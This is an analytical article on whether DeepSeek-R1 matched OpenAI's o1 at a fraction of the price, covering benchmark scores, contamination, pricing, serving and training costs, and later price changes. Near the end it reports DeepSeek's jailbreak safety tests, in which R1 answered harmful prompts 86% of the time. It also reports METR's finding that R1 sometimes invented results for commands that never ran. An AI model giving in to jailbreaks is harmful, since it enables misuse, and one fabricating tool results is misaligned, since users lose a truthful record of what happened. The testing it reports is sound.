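# DeepSeek's claim that R1 matched OpenAI's o1 at a fraction of the price

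## What DeepSeek announced in January 2025

The Chinese company DeepSeek released the large language model DeepSeek-R1 on 20 January 2025. DeepSeek (2025) announced it with the line "Performance on par with OpenAI-o1". OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, had opened o1 to outside developers less than five weeks earlier, charging $60 for the same amount of output that DeepSeek sold for $2.19. People soon combined the performance claim with the price difference and said that R1 matched o1 at a fraction of the price. Within a week, this was the standard explanation for a one-day fall of close to $600 billion in the market value of Nvidia, which makes the chips that most AI companies use.

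DeepSeek, a start-up based in Hangzhou, had shown a preview of R1 in November 2024. In December it published DeepSeek-V3, the conventional language model on which it built R1.

### Reasoning models and o1

A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out a long chain of working before it answers, whereas an ordinary chatbot starts answering at once. Given a hard equation, a reasoning model tries an approach, checks the steps, and often switches to another approach. It writes this working in tokens, the units of text that language models read and write, which average roughly three quarters of an English word. A longer chain uses more tokens, so it takes more computing and more time.

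OpenAI previewed o1, the first widely known model of this kind, on 12 September 2024. *Learning to reason with LLMs* (OpenAI, 2024) reported that o1's accuracy rose steadily with more training, and also rose with more computing spent on each answer. One test was the 2024 AIME, a mathematics exam for strong American high-school students. GPT-4o, OpenAI's ordinary model, solved 12% of the problems on average, while a then-unreleased o1 model solved 74%.

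The name "o1" covers several versions with different scores. In September, customers got o1-preview, which solved about 45% of the same AIME problems. The full o1 reached ChatGPT in early December. On 17 December, OpenAI (2024) released a further-trained version to developers, at first only those in its top usage tier, and reported 79.2% on AIME. DeepSeek compared R1 with this last version, which OpenAI calls o1-2024-12-17 and DeepSeek calls o1-1217.

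The December release also let developers control how long o1 reasons, with an effort setting of low, medium or high. A higher setting generally improves the score but uses more tokens. An o1 score and the cost of getting it therefore depend on both the version and the setting.

Outsiders can use o1 through OpenAI's services but cannot download it or read its raw reasoning. In ChatGPT they see a summary instead. OpenAI said it wanted to be able to monitor the unedited reasoning for signs of manipulation, and it also cited competitive advantage. The software developer Simon Willison (2024), in *Notes on OpenAI’s new o1 chain-of-thought models*, took the second reason to mean that OpenAI did not want rivals training their models on o1's reasoning. He disliked that the reasoning was hidden, partly because customers pay for those tokens.

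Customers pay for reasoning tokens at the output rate. A sample response in OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, a later guide for developers, contains 1,186 output tokens, of which 1,024 are reasoning. At o1's price, that response would cost about seven cents, including about six cents for reasoning that the customer never sees.

### How DeepSeek made R1

DeepSeek started from DeepSeek-V3 Base, a model with 671 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets. It then applied reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error against a reward. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, describe the procedure. The model receives a problem with a checkable answer, in mathematics or programming for instance, and generates 16 attempts at it. A correct attempt earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one 0, according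 to Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek’s AI models*, and there is a separate reward for laying out the response in the required format. The algorithm then grades each attempt against its own group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward for attempt $i$, and $A_i$, its "advantage", measures how much better or worse it did than the other attempts. Suppose that 4 of the 16 attempts are right and all 16 have the correct format. Each right attempt then has an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6, and training adjusts the parameters to make the right ones more likely. Nobody has to write an example solution. A problem that the model always or never solves provides no training signal, because every advantage is zero.

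The first model trained this way, R1-Zero, improved from 15.6% to 77.9% on the 2024 AIME during training, and its responses grew much longer without any instruction to write more. They were also hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. For R1, DeepSeek therefore first trained the model on a few thousand examples of readable reasoning, then repeated the reinforcement learning with an added reward for keeping to one language. It then trained the model on a mixture of reasoning and ordinary writing, and finished with another round of reinforcement learning that also rewarded helpful and harmless answers.

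DeepSeek released R1 with open weights, which means it published the model's parameters so that anyone with enough hardware can download and run it. The permissive MIT licence allows commercial use. Users of DeepSeek's own service can read R1's reasoning in full, and DeepSeek explicitly permits distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. DeepSeek itself used distillation to make six smaller models from R1, which it released on the same day. By September 2025, people had downloaded R1 from the model-sharing site Hugging Face 10.9 million times, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*.

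### The wordings of the claim

DeepSeek sometimes said that R1 matched o1 without qualification and sometimes limited the claim to certain kinds of task. The English release has "Performance on par with OpenAI-o1" at the top and the narrower "Math, code, and reasoning tasks on par with OpenAI-o1" further down. The Chinese release, as translated in Geopolitechs' *DeepSeek Launches Next-Generation Model on Par with OpenAI-o1 Official Version*, similarly limits the claim to "tasks such as mathematics, coding, and natural language reasoning". It compares R1 with the "official version" of o1 rather than the weaker preview. TestingCatalog's *Open source DeepSeek-R1 challenges OpenAI's o1 in advanced benchmarks* (2025) reproduced DeepSeek's launch post on X, which opened with the unqualified claim.

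DeepSeek worded its claim most carefully in the technical report it published alongside the model. The abstract describes R1's performance as comparable to that of OpenAI-o1-1217 "on reasoning tasks". This specifies the version of o1 and the kind of task, both of which the slogan omits.

DeepSeek later rewrote the paper, and *Nature* published a peer-reviewed version in September 2025. This version does not mention o1 in its abstract or main text. Guo and colleagues instead claim that R1 does better on "verifiable tasks" than comparable models that learned from human demonstrations, and they leave the comparison with other companies' models to the supplement. DeepSeek's revised technical report has the same new abstract. Its appendix still includes the table of scores for R1 and o1-1217, and DeepSeek still describes the two there as on par in mathematics.

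In January, some headlines made stronger claims than the articles beneath them. VentureBeat's headline, *Open source DeepSeek-R1 uses pure reinforcement learning to match OpenAI o1*, continued "at 95% less cost", but the article described R1 as a model that "nearly matches" o1. A newsletter item, *DeepSeek releases R1, R1-Zero, and six smaller distilled models*, had "matches top models" in its heading and used "comparable" and "on reasoning tasks" only in the text. Geopolitechs introduced its translation by writing, without qualification, that R1 "matches OpenAI-o1's official release". Some outlets were more careful. Verdict, for example, reported that DeepSeek claimed a match "on certain AI benchmarks".

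### The scores

A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions or tasks with a scoring rule. DeepSeek's comparison has 21 rows, and ten of them, including all three tests in Chinese, have no figure for o1-1217. The other eleven are below. Scores are percentages except for the Codeforces rating.

| Benchmark | What it measures | o1-1217 | R1 |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| MMLU | General knowledge, by multiple choice | 91.8 | 90.8 |
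| DROP | Questions about a passage that require counting, sorting or arithmetic | 90.2 | 92.2 |
| GPQA Diamond | PhD-level questions in physics, chemistry and biology | 75.7 | 71.5 |
| SimpleQA | Short questions about little-known facts | 47.0 | 30.1 |
| LiveCodeBench | Recent programming-contest problems | 63.4 | 65.9 |
| Codeforces (percentile) | Share of human contestants that the model outperforms in programming contests | 96.6 | 96.3 |
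| Codeforces (rating) | The same contests, on a scale like that of chess ratings | 2061 | 2029 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Repairing reported faults in real software projects | 48.9 | 49.2 |
| Aider-Polyglot | Editing code in several programming languages | 61.7 | 53.3 |
| AIME 2024 | Mathematics exam for strong high-school students | 79.2 | 79.8 |
| MATH-500 | 500 competition mathematics problems | 96.4 | 97.3 |

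Several rows, including AIME and GPQA Diamond, report pass@1, the average share of problems solved on a single attempt. To reduce random variation, DeepSeek ran R1 on every AIME problem 64 times and averaged the results, so a problem solved in 48 runs counts as three quarters solved.

DeepSeek measured only R1's scores itself. It took the o1-1217 scores from official reports because, it said, the model was hard to access from mainland China. Five of them (MMLU, GPQA Diamond, SWE-bench Verified, AIME and MATH-500) match the figures OpenAI gave when it released o1-1217. For SimpleQA, DeepSeek lists 47, but OpenAI's figure for o1-1217 is 42.6. The 47 appears in the system card, or safety report, that OpenAI (2024) published for the o1 version of 5 December. DeepSeek seems to have used the earlier version's score, which makes R1's deficit on SimpleQA look larger than it should. OpenAI's release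 announcement does not include the remaining five rows.

### The prices

Developers reach both models through an API, which lets their software send text to a model and get text back. The API list price is the provider's public price per million tokens, with separate rates for input, which the model reads, and output, which it writes. Providers charge less for cached input, which is text they have recently processed and kept, such as a long document that a user asks several questions about in a row. DeepSeek published its rates in the release, and o1's are in OpenAI's *o1*, the model's page in the company's developer documentation.

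| Price per million tokens | R1 | o1 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Input | $0.55 | $15.00 |
| Cached input | $0.14 | $7.50 |
| Output | $2.19 | $60.00 |

o1 costs about 27 times as much as R1 for input and for output, and more than 50 times as much for cached input. The "95%" in the VentureBeat headline is, if anything, a little low: the discount on output is about 96%. Both companies count the reasoning as output.

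### Three ideas in one sentence

"R1 matched o1 at a fraction of the price" combines at least two claims, and by the end of January 2025 people were also using it to assert a third.

One claim was that R1 was as capable as o1. Testing it requires specifying the version of o1, its effort setting, and the kind of work.

In January DeepSeek published a list price, which the seller sets. This is easily confused with the serving cost, which is what the provider spends to run the model for its users, or with the training cost, which is the computing cost of making the model. (Published training costs usually leave out staff, failed runs and hardware that the company already owns.) Neither cost can be inferred from the price alone, because the seller may be accepting a loss or taking a wide margin.

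The last idea is that R1 meant the United States had lost its lead in AI and the world would need far fewer chips than investors had assumed. Both claims came from commentators and investors, and neither appears in DeepSeek's release. They do not follow from the other two ideas without further assumptions about how far ahead American companies were and what buyers do when computing gets cheaper.

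## Whether R1 matched o1

"Matched" can mean three things. In the weakest sense, R1 and o1 scored about the same on the tests DeepSeek chose to publish. In a stronger sense, they would score about the same on new tests of the same kind, with problems neither company could have trained on. In the strongest sense, which is probably how most people understood the headlines, they were equally good across the range of work people give them. There is good evidence for the weakest sense. There is less evidence for the other two, and most of it favours o1.

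### The tests DeepSeek chose

o1 leads in six of the eleven rows that have a score for both models, and R1 leads in five. Two of o1's six are the Codeforces percentile and rating, so if Codeforces is counted once, each model leads in five.

o1 compares better with R1 on the size of its leads than on the number of benchmarks it wins. Its three widest leads are on SimpleQA (12.5 points, even with o1's score corrected to 42.6), Aider-Polyglot (8.4 points) and GPQA Diamond (4.2 points). R1's widest lead is only 2.5 points, on LiveCodeBench, and the o1 score there is doubtful. The January version of the technical report, *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), lists 63.4 for both o1-1217 and an o1 model from September 2024. On AIME, o1 improved from 74% to 79% between September and December, so an exact tie in programming would be surprising. DeepSeek may have reused the older score,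 in which case R1's lead over the December model is unknown.

DeepSeek copied o1's scores rather than testing o1 itself, so the two models may have been tested under different conditions. DeepSeek tried to standardize some conditions by using prompts from simple-evals, a set of test scripts that OpenAI publishes, for MMLU, DROP, GPQA Diamond and SimpleQA. But small differences in prompts or permitted response length can shift a score by a point or two, and several of the leads are no bigger than that.

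Chance matters too. AIME 2024 has 30 problems, so each is worth 3.3 percentage points, and R1's lead of 0.6 points is less than a fifth of one problem. Averaging 64 runs removes most of the luck in R1's individual attempts. It does not remove the luck in which 30 problems the examiners happened to set. For a model that solves about 80% of such problems, the standard error (the typical size of the chance error) from that source could be as large as

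$$\sqrt{\frac{0.8 \times 0.2}{30}} \approx 0.073,$$

or about 7 points. Another set of problems could easily have put o1 ahead. On this evidence nobody can say that R1 beat o1 at AIME, but "on par" is a fair description. R1's deficit of 32 rating points on Codeforces, which DeepSeek estimated from ten contests, is similarly uninformative.

The other ten rows have no o1 score, so they cannot support the claim that R1 matched o1. They include a test of following instructions, a harder version of MMLU, and two tests in which another AI model judges open-ended answers. The comparison is narrower than the full table makes it look, because only ten different tests have scores for both models.

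A company also decides which results to publish, and it has reason to prefer the flattering ones. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks progress in AI, reviewed R1 shortly after its release and called the six-to-five split about as close as anyone could expect. It thought o1 was probably slightly better overall because of this publication bias, but that the difference was not large and the models should be comparable for most uses.

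In DeepSeek's defense, it reported the benchmarks on which R1 lost. It also acknowledged that o1 outperforms R1 on Aider, which it attributed to how little reinforcement learning R1 had received on software engineering. Its choice of benchmarks was limited because at least six of the o1 scores come from OpenAI's own publications, and OpenAI had reasons to publish tests on which o1 did well. Epoch AI's view that the two models were nearly tied, with o1 slightly ahead, still seems about right.

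### New tests of the same kind

A model can do well on an old test because it has already been exposed to the questions, which researchers call contamination. *MathArena* (Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways this happens. The problems may appear in the training data, or the developers may use the test to choose between versions of their model, which gradually fits the model to that test.

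R1's training data may have included AIME 2024 problems, because the exam took place early that year and the training data of R1's base model runs to July. DeepSeek may also have chosen methods that do especially well on AIME, because early in development it used AIME as its main validation set and judged by those scores whether an approach was working.

To keep test questions out of the training data, DeepSeek deleted any text that shared a sequence of ten consecutive words or word fragments with a test question or its solution. This removed about six million texts in mathematics alone. For the later stages of training, DeepSeek took competition problems only from before 2023 and applied the same filter. It acknowledges that the filter can miss a web page that rewords a problem, and that tests released before 2024 may therefore be contaminated. The filter could also have missed a reworded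 AIME 2024 problem.

There is evidence that AIME 2024 scores overstated the ability of reasoning models in general. Balunovic and colleagues compared each model's scores on the 2024 and 2025 exams, using the scores of human contestants at the same rank in each year to adjust for differences in difficulty. Most models scored 10 to 20 points higher on the 2024 exam than expected after this adjustment.

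AIME 2025 is a fairer test because it took place in February 2025, after both models were released. When DeepSeek revised its report, it added its own figures for this exam, which were 75% for R1 and 80% for o1. R1 scored about five points lower than on the 2024 exam, while o1 scored about one point higher. This would be expected if contamination had helped R1 more, but five points is only one and a half problems out of 30, so the evidence is weak.

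DeepSeek also reports scores on the 2024 AMC 12, an easier exam that strong students take before AIME. R1 scored 143.7 out of 150 and o1 scored 141.0, a difference of less than half the value of one question. Students qualify for the USA Mathematical Olympiad based on their AMC score plus ten times their AIME score out of 15. R1 gets 256.7 and o1 gets 261.0 by that formula, both above the cutoff of 251.5 that DeepSeek cites.

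Balunovic and colleagues ran both models themselves, four times on each problem. They also used the February 2025 round of HMMT, a harder student competition run by Harvard and MIT. They tested o1 at medium effort, so a higher setting might have widened its lead.

| Contest | R1 | o1 (medium effort) |
|---|---:|---:|
| AIME 2025 | 70.0% ± 8.2 | 81.7% ± 6.9 |
| HMMT, February 2025 | 41.7% ± 8.8 | 48.3% ± 8.9 |

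The margins are 95% confidence intervals, and they overlap in both contests. Neither result would settle the matter alone, but o1 is ahead in both, as it is in DeepSeek's own AIME 2025 figures. (Even these contests were not entirely new. The researchers found similar versions of eight AIME problems and one HMMT problem online, though mostly of the easier ones.)

R1 was probably somewhat behind o1 on new mathematics problems, but it was much closer to o1 than to earlier models. On the same AIME 2025 problems, GPT-4o solved 12% and DeepSeek-V3 solved 25%.

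Both companies' models did badly when they had to write proofs. On the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad, human graders gave R1 an average of 2.0 points out of 42. They gave o1-pro, a version of o1 that uses more computing power, an average of 1.2. The median human contestant scored 15. The exam had only six problems, which is too few to show whether R1 or o1-pro is better at proofs.

For ordinary questions, the best evidence of a match comes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people type in a question, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The site turns the votes into chess-style ratings. An optional setting called "style control" adjusts the ratings for voters' tendency to prefer long and neatly formatted answers. With that adjustment, according to *DeepSeek-R1*, R1 shared first place with o1 and Google's Gemini-Exp-1206 on 24 January 2025.

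Contamination is much less of a worry here, because users write their own questions. But voters choose the answer they like better, and many cannot check whether an answer to a difficult question is correct. The ranking also dates from four days after R1's release. With few votes, ratings are uncertain, and models of somewhat different quality can share a rank.

### Other kinds of work

Epoch AI expected the models to be comparable for most uses, but it relied on DeepSeek's table, which mostly covers questions with short, checkable answers of the kind R1 was rewarded for producing in training. Tests of other abilities are therefore better evidence of whether R1 matched o1 in the strongest sense.

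One of them is ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles. Each puzzle has a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. The designers wanted puzzles that a model could not solve from memory. ARC Prize's *An Analysis of DeepSeek's R1-Zero and R1* (2025) gives these results:

| Model | Puzzles solved | Average tokens per puzzle |
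|---|---:|---:|
| R1 | 15.8% | 6,000 |
| o1, low effort | 20.5% | 7,000 |
| o1, medium effort | 31% | 13,000 |
| o1, high effort | 35% | 22,000 |

ARC Prize described R1 as "competitive with" o1, but it was comparing R1 with o1 at low effort. At high effort, o1 solved more than twice as many puzzles as R1. Much of that advantage probably comes from longer reasoning, since o1 at high effort wrote almost four times as many tokens. At low effort, o1 wrote about as much as R1 and scored less than five points higher.

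Whether it is fair to compare R1 with o1 at high effort depends on the purpose of the comparison. Comparing them at similar lengths of reasoning is a better way to judge the underlying models, but someone with a hard problem to solve will use the best setting available, and R1 did not come with an equivalent to o1's high-effort setting. R1's users can instead use more computing power by running it many times on the same problem and taking the most common answer. DeepSeek raised R1's score on AIME 2024 from 79.8% to 86.7% this way, using 64 attempts per problem. The ARC results do not include R1 used in this way.

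METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, tested R1 on longer tasks. Its *DeepSeek-R1 Evaluation Results* covers 76 tasks in areas such as software engineering, cyberattacks and AI research. The model works as an agent, typing commands into a computer, reading the results and deciding what to do next. METR had timed human experts on most of the tasks, which took them between five minutes and eight hours. It then fitted a curve relating the model's chance of success to the time a human needs, and used it to find the task length at which that chance is 50%.

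For R1 this length was slightly over 35 minutes, a little longer than o1-preview's. DeepSeek-V3 reached almost 33 minutes, so R1's extra training made little difference to this kind of work.

R1 did worse than o1 on RE-Bench, METR's set of research-engineering tasks, where the aim is to get the best result on a machine-learning problem within a time limit. METR gave each model many short runs and counted only the best one. With a total of 16 hours, R1 did about as well as o1 with one hour.

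The small improvement over V3 surprised METR, because R1 was so much better than V3 on some of DeepSeek's own tests. It was about 30 points ahead on LiveCodeBench and 38 percentile points ahead on Codeforces. But it gained only seven points on SWE-bench Verified and about four on Aider, the two tests closest to everyday software work. One explanation that fits all these results is that reinforcement learning made R1 much better at self-contained problems like those it had practised, but only slightly better at long tasks that require using tools and recovering from mistakes.

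METR's results may understate what R1 could do. METR did only a moderate amount of elicitation, its term for adjusting the software around an agent to get the best out of it. Less than a week of adjustments had already improved R1 noticeably on practice tasks. R1 also had no built-in function calling, the standard way for a model to request an action from another program, so METR had it write commands as blocks of code. R1 sometimes wrote several commands when METR had asked for one, or invented the result of a command that had never run. METR thought basic training in agent work could improve R1 significantly.

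That is a good reason to expect more from R1's successors, but it gives much less support to the claim that R1 matched o1 in January 2025, because customers who wanted an agent at the time had to use R1 as it was. DeepSeek listed tool use among R1's weaknesses.

METR compared the models again in June 2025 on a different and larger set of tasks, so the new task lengths are not comparable with the earlier 35 minutes. This time it also published a figure for o1. The 50% length was 27 minutes for R1, 39 for o1 and 22 for o1-preview. R1-0528, the update that DeepSeek released in May 2025, reached 31. The 95% intervals are wide, running from 14 to 51 minutes for R1 and from 18 to 82 for o1. METR dates this o1 to 5 December 2024, which suggests it was the version before the one DeepSeek used for comparison. The best estimates put R1 between o1-preview and o1, but these data cannot rule out a tie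 with o1.

The widest gap is in DeepSeek's own safety tests, which appear in the revised *DeepSeek-R1*. DeepSeek combined questions on harmful subjects with "jailbreaks", instructions designed to trick a model into answering. R1 gave unsafe responses 86% of the time, compared with 12% for o1. DeepSeek's online service adds a filter that checks conversations for risky content. With it, R1's rate fell to 4%, but the service refused 87% of the requests. The downloadable version of R1 doesn't include the filter, so anyone who uses it has to build their own.

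## What the price difference measured

The 27-fold ratio between o1 and R1 compares only their list prices. Much of the coverage in early 2025 confused list price with serving cost, training cost and the user's cost per finished task. OpenAI has never published what it spent to serve or train o1, so outsiders can compare the two models directly only on list price and cost per task.

### The bill for a finished task

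A customer who wants a problem solved pays for every token the model writes along the way, including those in failed attempts:

$$\text{cost per solved task} = \frac{\text{price per token} \times \text{tokens per attempt}}{\text{share of attempts that succeed}}$$

A cheap model that writes needlessly long answers or often fails can therefore cost more than its list price suggests. ARC Prize published the average cost of an attempt at one of its visual puzzles, which was $0.06 for R1 and $0.43 to $1.31 for o1, depending on the effort setting. By this measure, o1 cost 7 to 22 times as much as R1. That gap is smaller than the list prices imply, which is odd because o1 also wrote more tokens per puzzle, and that should have made the gap larger.

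The reason is that ARC Prize's figure for R1, six cents for 6,000 tokens, works out to $10 per million, more than four times what DeepSeek charged. The same calculation for o1 gives about $60, its list price. ARC Prize does not say whose price it used for R1, but an outside host's seems likely. Its figures for R1-Zero also come to $10 per million, and it ran that model on two outside hosts, Baseten and Hyperbolic. At DeepSeek's price of $2.19, an attempt would have cost 1.3 cents, and o1 would have been 33 to 100 times as expensive.

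Dividing by the share of puzzles solved narrows the gap again, since o1 solved more of them.

| Model | Cost per attempt | Puzzles solved | Cost per solved puzzle |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| R1, at $10 per million tokens | $0.06 | 15.8% | $0.38 |
| R1, at DeepSeek's price | $0.013 | 15.8% | $0.08 |
| o1, low effort | $0.43 | 20.5% | $2.10 |
| o1, medium effort | $0.79 | 31% | $2.55 |
| o1, high effort | $1.31 | 35% | $3.74 |

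o1 cost 25 to 45 times as much per solved puzzle as R1 at DeepSeek's price, and about 6 to 10 times as much at the higher rate. Even these ratios slightly overstate R1's advantage, because there may be no price at which R1 could have solved some of the puzzles that o1 solved at high effort.

Some customers had good reasons to pay an outside host. METR ran R1 through a company called Fireworks so that its test tasks would not end up in DeepSeek's training data, and a business with confidential documents might have made the same choice. METR estimated that R1 was 5 to 28 times cheaper than models of similar ability, depending on the host. It compared R1 with the best models of seven months earlier and did not name o1.

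On long tasks the saving could disappear. R1 needed a 16-hour budget on METR's research-engineering tasks to do about as well as o1 did in one hour. If both models use tokens at a similar rate, R1 would need 16 times as many, and o1 would cost less than twice as much as R1 at DeepSeek's price. At $10 per million tokens, R1 would cost more than o1. This calculation is rough because METR set the budgets in hours rather than tokens, but it applies to the kind of work on which R1 was weakest.

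### The cost of serving R1

Epoch AI attributed most of the difference in list price to profit margins. It thought DeepSeek was selling R1 for little more than it cost to run, while OpenAI was charging a large markup on o1. It said R1 might also be a more efficient model.

R1 is cheap to run for its size. DeepSeek divided most of the model into blocks of parameters called "experts". In each layer that has them, the model sends a token to 8 of 256 experts, plus one that handles every token. As a result, only 37 billion of the 671 billion parameters are active for any one token, and the model does about an eighteenth of the arithmetic it would do if all of them were.

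DeepSeek also reduced the memory each conversation uses. A language model generates each token using stored data about all the earlier ones. This data grows as the reasoning gets longer, taking up memory that could otherwise hold other customers' requests. DeepSeek's method, multi-head latent attention, compresses the data, but the chips then have to do more arithmetic on long texts.

OpenAI has not disclosed o1's size or design, so nobody outside the company can say how much of this it was already doing. DeepSeek, however, published enough about its own costs to test half of Epoch AI's argument. On 1 March 2025 it released figures for a single day of serving V3 and R1. The Decoder reported that the two models had processed 608 billion input tokens, 56.3% of them from the cache, and written 168 billion output tokens. Analytics Vidhya's *DeepSeek #OpenSourceWeek Day 6* (2025) gives the prices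 DeepSeek used to convert this traffic into revenue:

| Tokens | Billions | R1's price per million | Revenue |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Cached input | 342 | $0.14 | $48,000 |
| Other input | 266 | $0.55 | $146,000 |
| Output | 168 | $2.19 | $368,000 |

The total is about $562,000. DeepSeek put the day's computing at $87,072, assuming that it rented its Nvidia H800 chips for $2 an hour each, which works out at around 1,800 chips running day and night. The surplus is 545% of the cost:

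$$\frac{562{,}027 - 87{,}072}{87{,}072} \approx 5.45$$

DeepSeek called this margin theoretical because it had priced every token at R1's full rate. But its website and app were free, V3 was much cheaper than R1, and customers got a discount at night. Actual revenue was "substantially lower", according to Capital Brief's *China's DeepSeek reveals massive 'theoretical' margins*. The cost figure also covers only chip rental, not staff, research or training.

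The disclosure therefore cannot show whether DeepSeek as a whole made money. It is much better evidence about the price of R1. Even if the entire day's cost is charged to the output tokens, with input treated as free, a million of them cost DeepSeek about 52 cents. It sold them for $2.19. V3 and R1 have the same architecture, so averaging over the two should not distort this much. Epoch AI was probably wrong that DeepSeek was selling R1 at close to cost, at least by the end of February. (In January, with fewer users to keep the chips busy, each token may have cost more.)

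That makes it harder to explain the price gap by margins alone. The ratio of two prices is the ratio of the serving costs multiplied by the ratio of the markups, where a markup is price divided by serving cost:

$$\frac{P_{\text{o1}}}{P_{\text{R1}}} = \frac{C_{\text{o1}}}{C_{\text{R1}}} \times \frac{M_{\text{o1}}}{M_{\text{R1}}} \approx 27$$

By DeepSeek's figures, it charged about 6.5 times what R1 cost to serve. If o1 had cost no more to serve than R1, OpenAI would have been charging about 175 times its cost, which is hard to believe. If OpenAI instead charged 20 times its cost, still an enormous markup, then o1 cost about nine times as much per token to serve as R1, and the difference in cost accounted for more of the price gap than the difference in markup. The true split is unknown, but R1 was probably a good deal cheaper to run.

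Outside hosts charged much more than DeepSeek for the same model, probably in part because of scale. A model with hundreds of experts runs efficiently only when it gets enough simultaneous requests to keep all of them busy, and DeepSeek had far more traffic than a host that had just begun to offer R1. DeepSeek also moves machines to research and training at night, when demand drops, whereas a company that only hosts models has to pay for idle chips.

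### The cost of training R1

The widely quoted training cost of less than $6 million is mainly for V3, the model DeepSeek built R1 from. Epoch AI reconstructed the figure from the V3 technical report. DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens with 2,048 H800 chips, and each trillion tokens took 3.7 days. That comes to 2.66 million chip-hours, or $5.3 million at $2 an hour. Including later stages of training, the total was 2.788 million chip-hours according to the research firm Sacra, or about $5.6 million.

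Some people suspected DeepSeek of hiding its real costs. Epoch AI checked the claim by estimating how much arithmetic the main training run needed, using the standard rule of six operations per active parameter per token:

$$6 \times (37 \times 10^{9}) \times (14.8 \times 10^{12}) \approx 3.3 \times 10^{24}$$

DeepSeek's chips could have done this in the reported 55 days at only about 23% of their maximum speed. Epoch AI therefore found the reported cost believable and, if anything, high for a model of this design.

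Turning V3 into R1 cost another $294,000, according to the supplement to DeepSeek's *Nature* paper, again at $2 per chip-hour. Before DeepSeek published that number, Epoch AI had estimated about $1 million. It assumed that the model generated 64 answers to each of 1,024 problems at each training step, as in DeepSeek's earlier work. The paper gives 16 answers to each of 32 problems. Epoch AI had therefore assumed 128 times too many answers per step, but its cost estimate was only three or four times too high. DeepSeek's chips presumably ran far less efficiently in this phase than Epoch AI had assumed, which offset part of the error.

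The two figures add up to about $5.9 million. This total is a notional rent for the chip hours used, and like most published training costs, it leaves out staff, experiments, failed runs and the purchase of the chips. The News International's *DeepSeek boasts 545% daily profitability potential* described the money as spending on chips, but buying 2,048 H800s would have cost tens of millions of dollars.

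The $5.9 million can usefully be compared with the published cost of another company's final training run. Comparing it with a company's whole research budget or the price of its data centers is misleading. No figure of either kind has been published for o1, so nobody can calculate R1's training cost as a fraction of o1's.

### Whether OpenAI's models contributed

A low training bill would also mean less if DeepSeek had relied on work that OpenAI had paid for. In late January 2025, OpenAI told the *Financial Times* that it had seen some evidence of distillation (training one model on another's outputs) and suspected DeepSeek, but it did not publish the evidence. OpenAI's terms forbid customers to use its models' outputs to build competing models.

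In the material accompanying its *Nature* paper, DeepSeek responded that it had trained V3's base model on ordinary web pages and e-books, and that some of those pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models. V3 may have learned from these answers indirectly, but DeepSeek said it had not deliberately added any. It also told the paper's reviewers that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning from OpenAI's models.

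Copying o1's reasoning would have been an effective shortcut. As Epoch AI pointed out, DeepSeek's own training showed that a limited number of worked examples, about 600,000, can turn a base model into a competent reasoner. But OpenAI hid o1's raw reasoning from its customers, so DeepSeek could not simply have collected it through the API. R1-Zero also made its large gains in mathematics through rewards for correct answers, without worked examples.

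The suspicion is harder to dismiss for V3, R1's base model. Reinforcement learning works much better on a strong base model because it gets more answers right at the start, which gives it more rewards to learn from. If OpenAI's outputs made V3 stronger, whether DeepSeek added them to the training data on purpose or collected them along with web pages, then OpenAI bore part of the cost of R1. Nobody has published a way to estimate how large a part. The dispute concerns only the cost of making R1, not the cost of running it or the price customers paid.

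### How long the gap lasted

The price gap narrowed within eleven days of R1's release for the kinds of task on which DeepSeek had claimed a match. On 31 January 2025 OpenAI released o3-mini, a smaller reasoning model, for $1.10 per million input tokens and $4.40 per million output tokens, almost exactly twice R1's prices. OpenAI said that o3-mini at medium reasoning effort matched o1 in mathematics, coding and science. The price of o1 itself remained $60 per million output tokens. OpenAI had announced o3-mini in December, so it did not create the model in response to R1, though competition may have influenced the price.

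In June 2025 OpenAI cut the price of o3, its more capable successor to o1, by 80%, from $40 to $8 per million output tokens. OpenAI said it had found more efficient ways to serve the same model. Since o3 had been on sale for less than two months, the original price probably also included a wide margin. This lends some support to Epoch AI's view of OpenAI's markups, although o3 is a different model from o1.

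By September the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US government's standards institute, NIST, had concluded that DeepSeek was the more expensive option. It compared DeepSeek's best model at the time, V3.1, with an American model of similar performance, which Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) identified as OpenAI's GPT-5 mini. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reported that the American model cost 35% less on average across 13 benchmarks. That makes DeepSeek's model about 54% more expensive, though MeriTalk reported the difference as 35%.

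CAISI's announcement was openly political. It quoted the Commerce Secretary saying that "American AI dominates" and credited President Trump's AI plan. But the agency does not seem to have decided the outcome in advance, because its next comparison favored DeepSeek. In NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro*, from May 2026, V4 Pro was cheaper than OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven benchmarks, with results ranging from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive. CAISI counted the full cost of tasks that both models solved. List prices would have been a poor guide, since V4 Pro's were more than twice as high for uncached input and about a fifth lower for output.

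DeepSeek's prices then moved in both directions. In May 2026 it made a 75% discount on V4 permanent, and in June it announced a peak-hour surcharge (Jiang, 2026, *DeepSeek bucks China’s AI price war with peak-hour surcharges for API services*). *DeepSeek Pushes the Frontier Again* reports that OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna, its cheapest model, by 80% at the end of July, to $0.20 for input and $1.20 for output. Two weeks later DeepSeek raised the peak output price of its small model, V4 Flash, from $0.28 to $1.32 (Rai, 2026, *DeepSeek increases prices for AI services by multiple times*). For a few weeks, V4 Flash's peak list price was higher than Luna's.

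DeepSeek released V4.1-Flash in September. Its off-peak prices were $0.15 for input and $0.60 for output, and its peak prices were double that (Franzen, 2026, *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash debuts with $0.003/1M off-peak cached-input rate*).

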